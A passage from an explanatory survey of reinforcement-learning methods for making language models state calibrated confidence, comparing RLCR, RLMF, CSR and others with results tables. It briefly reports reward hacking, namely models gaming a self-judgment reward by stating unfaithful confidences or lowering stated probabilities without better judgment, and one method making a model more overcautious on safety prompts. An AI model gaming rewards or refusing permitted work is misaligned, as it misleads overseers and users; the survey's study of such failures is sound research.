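The thresholds also show why a model scores best on average by stating its true probability. If it does, the rule keeps the answer at every threshold where answering gains points on average, and at no others. If a model is right 60% of the time but states 80%, the rule also keeps its answers at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, where answering loses points on average. The total loss is 0.04, or (0.8 − 0.6)².

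Other weights produce other proper scoring rules, provided that no range of thresholds has zero weight. The choice of weights reflects a guess about how much risk users will accept. If the scorer averages the original penalties without rescaling them, a right answer scores *q* and a wrong one scores *q* + ln(1 − *q*), which falls without limit as *q* approaches 1. Wu and colleagues also tried putting most of the weight near 0 and 1, for users who want either a best guess or near certainty. This gives a version of the logarithmic score with its extremes cut off.

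### RLCR on familiar and new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in two separate runs. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. The researchers deleted one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had reason to be unsure. The other run used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers from the Big-Math collection. Both runs omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that Bereket and Leskovec had found to cause overconfidence.

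The table compares RLCR with the original model, with training on a correctness reward alone, and with that same training plus a classifier. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. The new tasks include trivia and graduate-level science questions.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | AUROC, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
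|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics: correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
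| Mathematics: correctness and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On the trained tasks, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point and greatly reduced calibration error. The model trained on HotpotQA with a correctness reward was almost always certain, with an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC no better than chance. Most of RLCR's improvement came from removing this overconfidence. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, against 0.37 with the correctness reward, but a model with RLCR's accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would have scored about 0.24. Only about 0.03 of the improvement came from telling stronger answers from weaker ones.

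Calibration was much worse on new tasks. An ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is about half that of the correctness-trained models, but stated confidence still differs from actual accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average. Results on a single dataset can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. On CommonsenseQA, every method answered about 90% of questions correctly, so the correctness-trained model, which states 85% to 100% confidence on everything, looked well calibrated by coincidence.

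RLCR differs from ordinary training in both its reward and its prompt, which asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. The reward has the larger effect on calibration. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while an RLCR model told to skip the analysis still reached 0.09. Skipping the analysis cut the average answer from 249 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 113.

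After mathematics training, the written analyses were often generic and had little connection to particular steps of the solution. To improve them, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1. This lowered the ECE on new tasks from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks dropped to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

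Results on two other models were mixed. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, although it also fell on new tasks, from 0.29 to 0.17. For both models, accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points of the correctness-trained versions.

A model can be calibrated on individual answers and still state confidences that are inconsistent with one another. If a question has one right answer and the model gives different answers on different attempts, its confidences in those answers should add up to no more than 100%. For RLCR, the totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on new tasks. The stated confidences were still useful for choosing among answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, weighting each vote by its stated confidence selected the right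 answer more often than a simple majority vote did.

### Rewarding only the confidence

RLCR trains the answer and the confidence together, whereas *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains only the confidence. The model first writes an answer, which training treats as fixed, and the reward applies only to the confidence it then states. The reward therefore can't teach the model to answer wrongly on purpose, so the researchers could use the logarithmic score without a bonus for correctness.

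The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. To avoid infinite penalties, the scorer treats 0 as 0.1% and 10 as 99.9%. The penalty for a wrong answer is still much larger at a confidence of 10 (6.9) than at 9 (2.3). Stating 10 instead of 9 raises the expected score only if the model is at least 98% likely to be right. Under the Brier score, the threshold is 95%.

Training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, lowered the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63%, as intended. On QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers and the model rates each one it gives, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08. The 0.02 on TriviaQA was the lowest ECE of the five models tested. The other four, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, also improved, but their ECEs ranged from 0.03 to 0.15.

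A probe trained on the Llama 3 model's internal activity had a slightly lower ECE on TriviaQA (0.019) than the reinforcement-trained model, but carried over less well to new tasks. On medical exam questions, reinforcement training lowered the model's ECE from 0.45 to 0.11, while the probe's ECE was 0.21. On CommonsenseQA, the trained model's ECE was 0.29, no better than before training, although its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

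Separating confidence from the answer protects accuracy but may make confidence worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Damani and colleagues built a similar version with the Brier score, starting from their correctness-trained model and rewarding only the analysis and the confidence. It was reasonably well calibrated on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.08, but its AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers may help each other, and that a model already trained on correctness may be a bad starting point. The comparison does not separate these explanations.

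### Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues call their approach behavioural calibration because they test whether a model's decisions to answer or abstain suit the user's threshold. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with the averaged reward, using PPO, and tested it on competition problems. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), its calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE, was 0.03, compared with 0.22 for a model trained with PPO on correctness alone. The confidence reward did not visibly reduce accuracy, which was 75.5% with it and 70.5% with the correctness reward alone.

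BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, allowed a comparison with much larger models.

| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 4B, averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

The small model was far less accurate than GPT-5 but better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It was trained on this kind of problem with a reward for telling them apart, while the researchers only asked the large models, the leading ones in 2025, to state a probability. The result shows that a model doesn't need to be large or especially accurate to learn this skill. It doesn't show which of the models is better at it in general.

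The skill carried over only partly to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. After training, the model was better at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70), and its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. But it answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means that its stated confidence still averaged around 50%.

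PPO also produces a confidence estimate as a by-product. It learns to estimate the expected reward, and at the end of an answer this estimate is in effect a prediction of whether the answer is right. It was better calibrated than the stated confidence on BeyondAIME, with an error of 0.06, but worse on SimpleQA, with an error of 0.67.

### Scoring confidence during the reasoning

Readers can't tell from a single confidence for the whole answer which part is doubtful. Wu and colleagues had a model attach a confidence and a short explanation to each step of its final solution. The answer key covers only the final result, so they combined the step confidences into one number and scored that. One version multiplied them, which lets a model stay overconfident about each step. Ten steps at 80% multiply to about 11%, a sensible confidence for a wrong solution, even though no single step looks doubtful.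 Another version used the lowest step confidence, so the model had to mark at least one step as weak to lower the combined confidence.

When GPT-5 judged the steps, the version that used the lowest confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 on them, compared with 0.74 for the version that multiplied the confidences and 0.62 for the model before training. Although its calibration error was still 0.26, the model had learned something about where its solutions were likely to fail from a reward on the final answer alone, and a specific hedge depends partly on knowing this.

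*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) scores confidence while the model is still reasoning. Its method, RLCM, stops the reasoning at several points and has the model answer several times from each. The share of right answers shows how promising the reasoning was at that point. A probe estimates the same thing from the model's internal activity. The model gets the usual reward for a correct final answer plus a small bonus, which is the probe's average confidence at promising points minus its average at unpromising ones.

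This bonus is largest when the probe gives 100% at every promising point and 0% at every other point, so it is not a proper scoring rule. The probe stays near the true probabilities because its own training uses the logarithmic score. The bonus encourages the model to reason in a way that makes good and bad progress easier to tell apart.

On five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLCM had an average accuracy of 61.8% and an ECE of 0.09. GRPO with a correctness reward had 62.1% and 0.13, and RLCR did worse than both, with 61.0% and 0.19. The comparison is not quite fair to RLCR, because its confidence was the number the model wrote, while the confidence for the other two was read with a probe. Wang and colleagues also give the standard GRPO formula, which includes a division that Damani and colleagues removed. That division may have made RLCR more overconfident.

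A fairer test used the same probe throughout and changed only the reward. On AIME 2024, a Brier penalty on the final confidence alone gave an ECE of 0.22. Applying the penalty at intermediate points lowered it to 0.06, and replacing the penalty with the margin bonus made almost no further difference. On AIME 2025, the three figures were 0.32, 0.17 and 0.12, so the bonus helped there. Most of the improvement came from scoring confidence during the reasoning, not from the choice of formula. Users don't see the probe's confidence estimate unless a developer chooses to display it.

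In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) train a model to state two confidences in writing, one in its reasoning and one in its answer. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty. If the answer is right, the penalty is 0.4 times the squared difference between the two confidences. If it is wrong, the penalty is 0.15 times the square of the reasoning confidence. Lee and Lee compared RL-ARC with the earlier methods on two models trained on mathematics. Each table cell gives accuracy and ECE.

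| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, new tasks | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-8B, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 56.9%, 0.40 | 47.6%, 0.50 | 66.6%, 0.32 | 47.2%, 0.48 |
| Behavioural calibration | 54.8%, 0.23 | 47.0%, 0.22 | 66.0%, 0.17 | 51.4%, 0.31 |
| RLCR | 54.8%, 0.22 | 46.0%, 0.20 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 51.0%, 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5%, 0.18 | 47.3%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 | 51.6%, 0.17 |

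RL-ARC had the lowest ECE in every column and recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR lost on Qwen2.5-7B. But with the extra penalty, the reward is no longer quite proper. A model with a 60% chance of being right would maximise it by stating about 57% for the answer and 46% for the reasoning. If a model is overconfident on new tasks, stating slightly lower probabilities reduces its ECE even if it learns nothing more about which answers are wrong.

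Lee and Lee checked for this by randomly shuffling the Qwen2.5-7B model's confidences among its answers, which keeps their overall spread but breaks their link to particular questions. On mathematics, the shuffled confidences had an ECE of 0.19 and the real ones 0.18, so most of the gain over RLCR's 0.22 came from the spread alone. On new tasks, shuffling raised the ECE from 0.16 to 0.19, so most of the gain there came from matching confidences to questions. Yet the AUROC on those tasks was 0.54, the same as RLCR's and barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

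## Which uncertainty the stated confidence should match

The calibration rewards described so far compare a stated confidence with whether the answer was right, but a developer could choose another target. Suppose a small model, asked ten times for the capital of Australia, answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra", the correct answer, once. The stated confidence that earns the most reward depends on which target the developer chose.

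| What the confidence should match | Best report with "Sydney" | Best report with "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether this answer is right | 0% | 100% |
| How often the model is right on this question | 10% | 10% |
| How often the model gives this answer | 90% | 10% |

The two targets based on accuracy are closer than they look in the table. The model's accuracy on a question is the average of many right-or-wrong results, so a model that must state its confidence before answering does best by stating 10% under either target. Measuring that average requires sampling extra answers to each question, but gives a less noisy training signal.

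A model's consistency is how often it gives the same answer, and is a common estimate of the model's own uncertainty. If a model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" 90% of the time, factual calibration requires a stated confidence near zero, while faithful calibration requires 90%. Under RLCR, answering "Sydney" with a stated confidence of 90% earns a reward of −0.81, and with 10% it earns −0.01. If the reward is instead 1 minus the squared difference between stated confidence and consistency, the same two reports earn 1.00 and 0.36.

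The conflict is this sharp only if the model can recognise its repeated mistakes. Suppose it gives its usual answer nine times in ten on each of 100 questions, that answer is right for 80 of them, and the model cannot tell which 80. A reward for accuracy then trains it to state 80% confidence in its usual answers, which is close to the 90% that a reward for consistency would produce.

### The case for each target

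When a model answers "Sydney" to a question about the capital of Australia, the user needs to know how likely that answer is to be right. How consistently the model gives the answer is only a clue to that. If it gives the same wrong answer every time and states 100% confidence, its stated confidence is perfectly faithful to its consistency but misleads anyone who relies on it.

The argument for faithful calibration is about honesty. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. When a model is truly confident but wrong, they call the error an "honest mistake", and developers can reduce such mistakes only by giving models more knowledge. Faithfulness also applies to each answer separately, so Model A from the earlier example, which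 states 60% on everything, is calibrated but unfaithful on any answer where its consistency isn't 60%.

They also argue that faithful calibration is feasible because it depends only on the model's internal state, whereas a model may be unable to separate truths from errors. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by declining doubtful questions meant discarding 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still meant discarding about 28%. These figures support hedging over declining to answer, but they don't favour faithful hedges over other kinds, since RLCR also teaches a model to keep its guesses and label them.

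Consistency also has the practical advantage that developers can measure it without an answer key. In principle, they could therefore reward faithful confidence on contested questions, which Yona and colleagues leave aside. But a model that took the same side on the minimum wage in every sample would count as highly confident, regardless of the evidence.

Consistency is also only an estimate of the model's internal confidence. It depends on the sampling settings, since a model that always picks the most likely next token repeats itself almost exactly. Other estimators use token probabilities, and different estimators can disagree. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters was more faithful than one with 32 billion according to two estimators, but slightly less faithful according to sampling consistency. A reward for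 faithfulness therefore trains a model to match the particular estimate used to compute the reward.

### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to state confidence that matches the consistency of their answers. Their method, RLMF, rewards this faithfulness and strengthens the training signal when the model also correctly judges how faithful it has been. That judgment is a form of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking.

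The model writes its answer one sentence at a time and states a confidence between 0 and 1 after each. To estimate a sentence's consistency, a second language model compares it with other sampled answers to the same question. Each sampled answer counts as 1 if it agrees with the sentence, 0 if it conflicts and 0.5 if it does neither, and the consistency is the average. If 18 of 20 samples agree and 2 conflict, the consistency is 0.9. Training uses GRPO with groups of 32 answers, which also supply the samples for this estimate.

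The faithfulness reward for an answer is then

faithfulness = average over sentences of 1 − (stated confidence − consistency)²

The total reward gives this consistency reward a weight of 12. It adds a Brier-style reward for factual calibration and a correctness reward, each with a weight of 1, and two format rewards, each with a weight of 3. With these weights, the stated confidence that maximizes the total reward depends mostly on the model's consistency. For "Sydney", it is about 83%, so the factual calibration reward moves it only seven points below the model's consistency. The correctness reward still gives "Canberra" one extra point, which can make the model more accurate over time.

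The metacognitive part comes next. The trainer shows the model its own answer and asks how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that the stated confidences match its true internal confidence. It compares this prediction with the actual share of sentences whose stated confidence was within 0.10 of their consistency:

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

RLMF compares each answer with the group average separately for faithfulness and for the other rewards. If an answer is more faithful than average, RLMF multiplies its lead in faithfulness by 1 + *Z*. For example, two answers might each lead by 2 points, with every sentence within the 0.10 limit. If the model predicts a share of 0.9 for one answer and 0.3 for the other, their leads become 3.98 and 3.02. The multiplier is at least 1, so poor self-judgment never reduces an answer's original lead. Without the added 1, the average faithfulness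 score of a Llama model fell from 0.84 to 0.69 and its accuracy from 41% to 17%.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding *Z* as a separate reward. A model could hack this reward by stating unfaithful confidences and correctly predicting that they are unfaithful. The best version with this reward was about as faithful as RLMF, but its accuracy was only 22%.

A similar self-rating determines which questions are used for training. The model answers each candidate question in hedged prose and rates how well its hedges match its confidence. Training uses the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

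The second stage turns the confidence scores into words without further training. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, receives the answer, a list of hedging phrases matched to each sentence's score, and a description of the desired style. Its instructions are to insert suitable phrases, vary them and leave the facts unchanged. A developer can therefore change the style for a new audience without repeating the reinforcement learning. However, readers may interpret a phrase as expressing more or less confidence than the score it was matched to.

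### How well RLMF worked

The tests covered ten datasets, including trivia, science, mathematics and unanswerable questions. The faithfulness measure follows the approach of *MetaFaith* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. In its example, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", the claim about the birth year is less decisive than the claim about the profession. Each claim's score is 1 minus the gap between how decisive it is and how consistently the model makes it. Liu and colleagues average the scores so that all levels of consistency within the model's range have equal weight.

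The baselines were the *MetaFaith* prompt, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (which fine-tunes a model on hedged examples), and GRPO with the same rewards and questions as RLMF but without the scaling by *Z*.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness | Llama, accuracy | Qwen3 8B, faithfulness | Qwen3, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
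| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| GRPO without scaling | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, hedging phrases | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The reported gain of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning is for Qwen3, whose score rose from 0.51 to 0.83. Llama's score rose by 9%. Most of Qwen3's gain came from datasets other than PopQA, the trivia set used for reinforcement learning. The scaling raised Qwen3's score from 0.75 to 0.85 on PopQA and from 0.20 to 0.82 on HaluEval, a test of detecting hallucinations. Standard training also often led models to write garbled text after an unfinished confidence tag, so some of the 63% may reflect broken output rather than worse judgments of confidence.

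The transfer to other datasets is less surprising because, before reinforcement learning, the models went through supervised fine-tuning on answers to 200 questions from each of the ten tasks, with the measured consistency written after each sentence. Without this step, Qwen3's average score under RLMF was about 0.69.

The scale also makes weak methods look better than they are. If a model's consistency ranges from 0 to 1, always stating 100% scores 0.5, but always stating 50% scores 0.75. GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), tested with a metacognitive prompt, scored below that 0.75, and RLMF's scores of 0.83 and 0.84 are less than 0.1 above it. On PopQA, at least, the RLMF models' stated confidence rose with their consistency across the whole range, which a constant confidence could not do.

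Human raters preferred the hedges in RLMF's rewritten answers to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in 98% of comparisons for both diversity and naturalness, 96% for suitability to the context and 95% for helpfulness. These ratings measure how the hedges read, not whether people made better decisions with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the hedges and scored how decisive they were, which may have helped the rewritten answers keep their high faithfulness scores, although the researchers checked the scoring method against human judgments.

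The largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, and the tests did not use extended reasoning. A more basic limit is that the faithfulness reward targets consistency across samples, so a model that wrongly answers "Sydney" every time and states 100% confidence earns that reward in full. Only the two small factual terms count against it.

### What models learn about their own accuracy

A developer who wants low confidence on repeated mistakes might train directly on accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten small open models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to predict, through a probe, how much probability it would give to the right option. In the Sydney example, this target is 10%. They used supervised training with a squared error rather than reinforcement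 learning.

Training improved the usual measure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy. On topics held out from training, it rose from 0.04, for confidence that the untrained models wrote as a number, to 0.73 for the trained probe. The researchers then checked whether the probe's prediction followed accuracy or consistency, which they defined as how concentrated the model's probabilities were, from 0 for an even spread over the options to 1 for all the probability on one option. On a question with four options, a model that gives 90% to a wrong option and 10% to the right one has an accuracy of 0.10 and a consistency of 0.77.

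On held-out medical topics, one Qwen model's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out arithmetic topic was easy multiplication, which is similar to the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training set, whereas medical topics such as ophthalmology differ more from the other medical topics.

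To test this explanation, Yax and colleagues tried every trained model on every dataset. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked their accuracy on arithmetic but their consistency on science and medicine. The less an individual question resembled the training data, the more confidence tracked consistency rather than accuracy. The models learned to use consistency early in training and learned how accurate they were on particular kinds of question later.

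A model can use the consistency of its answers to set its confidence on any question, but it can learn how accurate it is on a particular subject only from results on similar questions. A model trained on geography questions might learn that it often confuses capitals with larger cities, and lower its confidence that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model trained only on arithmetic would probably keep its confidence close to its consistency, and remain confident in that answer. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case it may have no internal sign of the error.

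If the same is true of reinforcement learning, it would help explain why RLCR was much worse calibrated on new tasks. It would also narrow the practical difference between the two targets, because a model rewarded for accuracy would report something close to its consistency on tasks far from its training data. But the evidence comes from small models that answered without reasoning, and a model that can check its work or search for a source may find errors that its first answer gives no sign of.

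### Rewards that change the answers

A reward can also train the model's answers instead of its reported confidence. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) used the model's own confidence as the reward, with no answer key. The method, RLSF, generates ten answers to each question. It measures confidence in each answer as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. It then ranks the ten answers by confidence, trains a reward model on the rankings, and uses PPO to make high-ranking answers more likely.

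This can help where the right answers are also the confident ones, for instance because the model has reasoned its way to them. PPO raised the accuracy of the small model Phi-2 on CommonsenseQA from 54% to 61% and lowered its ECE from 0.25 to 0.20. It also lowered Gemma 2's ECE on easy science questions from 0.16 to 0.05, but made its calibration on arithmetic very slightly worse. Fine-tuning the models directly on the rankings, without reinforcement learning, raised the ECE on both multiple-choice sets.

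van Niekerk and colleagues also show a case in which Phi-2's or Gemma's kind of calibration gain leaves the answer unchanged: a model chose the same wrong option before and after training, but its probability fell from 0.993 to 0.712. A reward for confidence gives no direct reason to expect such a drop. If the model is more confident in "Sydney" than in "Canberra", RLSF rewards "Sydney" and can turn nine wrong answers out of ten into ten. The method can strengthen other tendencies in the same way. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 on a set of safety prompts, it became more overcautious, and they warn that existing biases could grow too.

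An answer key makes it possible to push repeated mistakes apart. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, reward right answers for agreeing with the rest of the group and wrong answers for disagreeing with it. If *a* is the share of the other answers in the group with the same meaning, the rewards are

- right answer: 1 + λ*a*
- wrong answer: λ(1 − *a*)

The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. In the Sydney group with λ = 1, each "Sydney" agrees with eight of the nine other answers and earns 0.11, while "Canberra" earns 1. Training therefore makes "Sydney" less common. If the model still doesn't know the capital, its wrong answers should vary more. With ten different answers, each would have a consistency of 10%, and the model would also be right 10% of the time. Faithful and factual calibration would then require the same stated confidence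 on this question.

In Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), a program calculates the model's confidence instead of the model stating it. The program samples 16 answers, groups them by meaning and converts their spread into a number, which is 100% if they all agree and 10% if they divide evenly among ten meanings. Yu and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on three other question sets as well.

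| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, original | ECE on HotpotQA, CSR | ECE on new sets, original | ECE on new sets, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Mistral | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

CSR also raised Llama's AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.71 to 0.91. Its average ECE and AUROC over the four sets were better than RLCR's and Rewarding Doubt's for all three models, but the AUROC comparison is uneven. For CSR, a question counted as correctly answered if at least half of the 16 answers were right, so a question with widely scattered answers automatically counted as wrong and received low confidence. The other two methods were evaluated on predicting whether a single answer was right.

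Rewarding scattered wrong answers can favour unusual mistakes over rare correct answers on hard questions. When λ reaches 1.2, a wrong answer that no other sample shares earns 1.2, while a right answer that no other sample shares earns 1. The right answer earns more only if over a sixth of the other samples agree with it. This may partly explain why Llama reached 27% accuracy on HotpotQA with CSR but 31% with a correctness reward alone. When the researchers removed the correctness reward, accuracy fell to about 3%.

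CSR can therefore correct a mistake that the model makes repeatedly, whereas RLMF would mostly train the model to state that mistake confidently and RLSF might reinforce it. CSR has been shown to work only on short factual answers, and it needs an answer key to determine which answers should converge. On a contested question, a developer would have to choose in advance which conclusion to favour.

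## Rewarding hedges in ordinary words and long answers

A probability attached to one short answer is the easiest kind of hedge to reward. A scorer can check the answer against a key, and "70%" means much the same to every reader. But an assistant's reply often runs to several paragraphs and hedges in words. Some of its claims are nearly certain and others are guesses, so no single probability fits the whole reply. The scorer therefore has to work out which claims each hedge covers and what probability it conveys.

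### One paragraph with three claims

Suppose a model writes this about Australia's capital:

> Canberra is the capital of Australia. Walter Burley Griffin, an American architect, won the competition to design it. The competition drew 137 entries.

Suppose also that the model is right 95% of the time on claims like those about the capital and the architect, but only 40% of the time on claims like the number of entries. A scorer can apply the Brier score to each claim, using the probability a reader would infer from the text, and average the three penalties. The table gives the expected penalties for four versions of the paragraph (lower is better).

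| Version | What the reader believes | Capital and architect, each | Number of entries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 100% for every claim | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| "Some of this may be wrong" at the end | 77% for every claim | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| "Probably" in every sentence | 70% for every claim | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| "Possibly 137 entries", the rest plain | 100%, 100% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

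This comparison favors the disclaimer by assuming that readers take it to mean 77%, the average accuracy of the three claims, when a real reader might ignore it. Even so, the disclaimer scores no better than three uniform hedges. The single well-placed hedge comes within 0.002 of the lowest possible penalty. Its position matters more than its exact wording. If a reader took "possibly" to mean 70%, the average penalty would rise only to 0.14, and the hedge would still beat the disclaimer at any reading below about 84%.

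Deleting the sentence about the entries would cut the average penalty to 0.05, so a model trained on this score alone would learn to leave out uncertain claims. A reward for long answers therefore also has to give credit for the information they contain.

### How people and models read "probably"

People interpret the same hedge differently, which the percentages in the table don't account for. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies in which members of the public put numbers on such phrases.

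| Phrase | Average reading | Range of study averages | Range of individual readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | not reported |
| Probable, probably | 70% | 66–74% | 20–100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

The individual ranges come from only four studies and include the most extreme answers, so most readers agree more closely than the ranges suggest. In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), an experiment with 924 people, best estimates had a standard deviation of 13 points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely". Much of the variation is between people. According to the reviews covered in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person reads a phrase fairly consistently, although other studies contradict this. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025)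 notes that context matters too, as people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than a rare one.

Official definitions of probability words differ, and readers' interpretations often don't match them. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% to the UN's climate panel and 60–90% to NATO. In the US intelligence guidelines that Wintle and colleagues tested, it means 55–80%. Their participants gave the range they thought a phrase covered, and when they weren't given definitions, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. A link to a table of definitions raised the overlap only to 39%, partly because about half the participants never opened it. Printing the numbers in brackets after the phrase raised it to 66%.

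The cost of this disagreement can be worked out for the Brier score. If a claim has probability *p* of being right and readers' interpretations vary, the average penalty is

(average reading − *p*)² + variance of the readings + *p*(1 − *p*)

With the standard deviations from the experiment, the variance adds about 0.02 for "likely" and 0.04 for "unlikely". On average across readers, both are less than the 0.07 lost in the Canberra example by hedging every sentence equally. The loss can be much larger for an individual reader, such as someone who reads "unlikely" as 85%.

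Language models rank these phrases in the same order as people do but assign them somewhat higher probabilities. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of 11 phrases conveys. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51%, compared with about 37% in an older synthesis of 20 human studies. Some of the gap could reflect changes in usage since those studies. But if a model serves as the reader during training and takes "possible" to mean 51%, the writer will learn to call a 50% chance "possible", and many people will take the word to mean a lower probability.

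Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50% every time. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), which they review, found another problem for simulated readers. Models interpret a hedged statement as more confident if they would judge the statement true themselves, and this effect is much larger than in people.

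### Linguistic calibration

If a hedge means whatever its reader takes it to mean, a scorer can grade the reader's beliefs instead of the text. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) developed the first training method based on this idea in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They define a model as linguistically calibrated for a given reader if the reader's forecasts after reading its text are calibrated, so the same text can be calibrated for one reader and not for another.

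Their training data came from TriviaQA. A language model turned each question into an open-ended request, such as one for a paragraph about the classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea. The model being trained writes the paragraph, and a reader uses it to assign a probability to each possible answer to the original question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives the right answer, here *Treasure Island*. If that probability is 90%, the reward is −0.11, and if it is 5%, the reward is −3.00. If the paragraph never mentions the title, the reward is −9.21, the lowest value the scorer allows.

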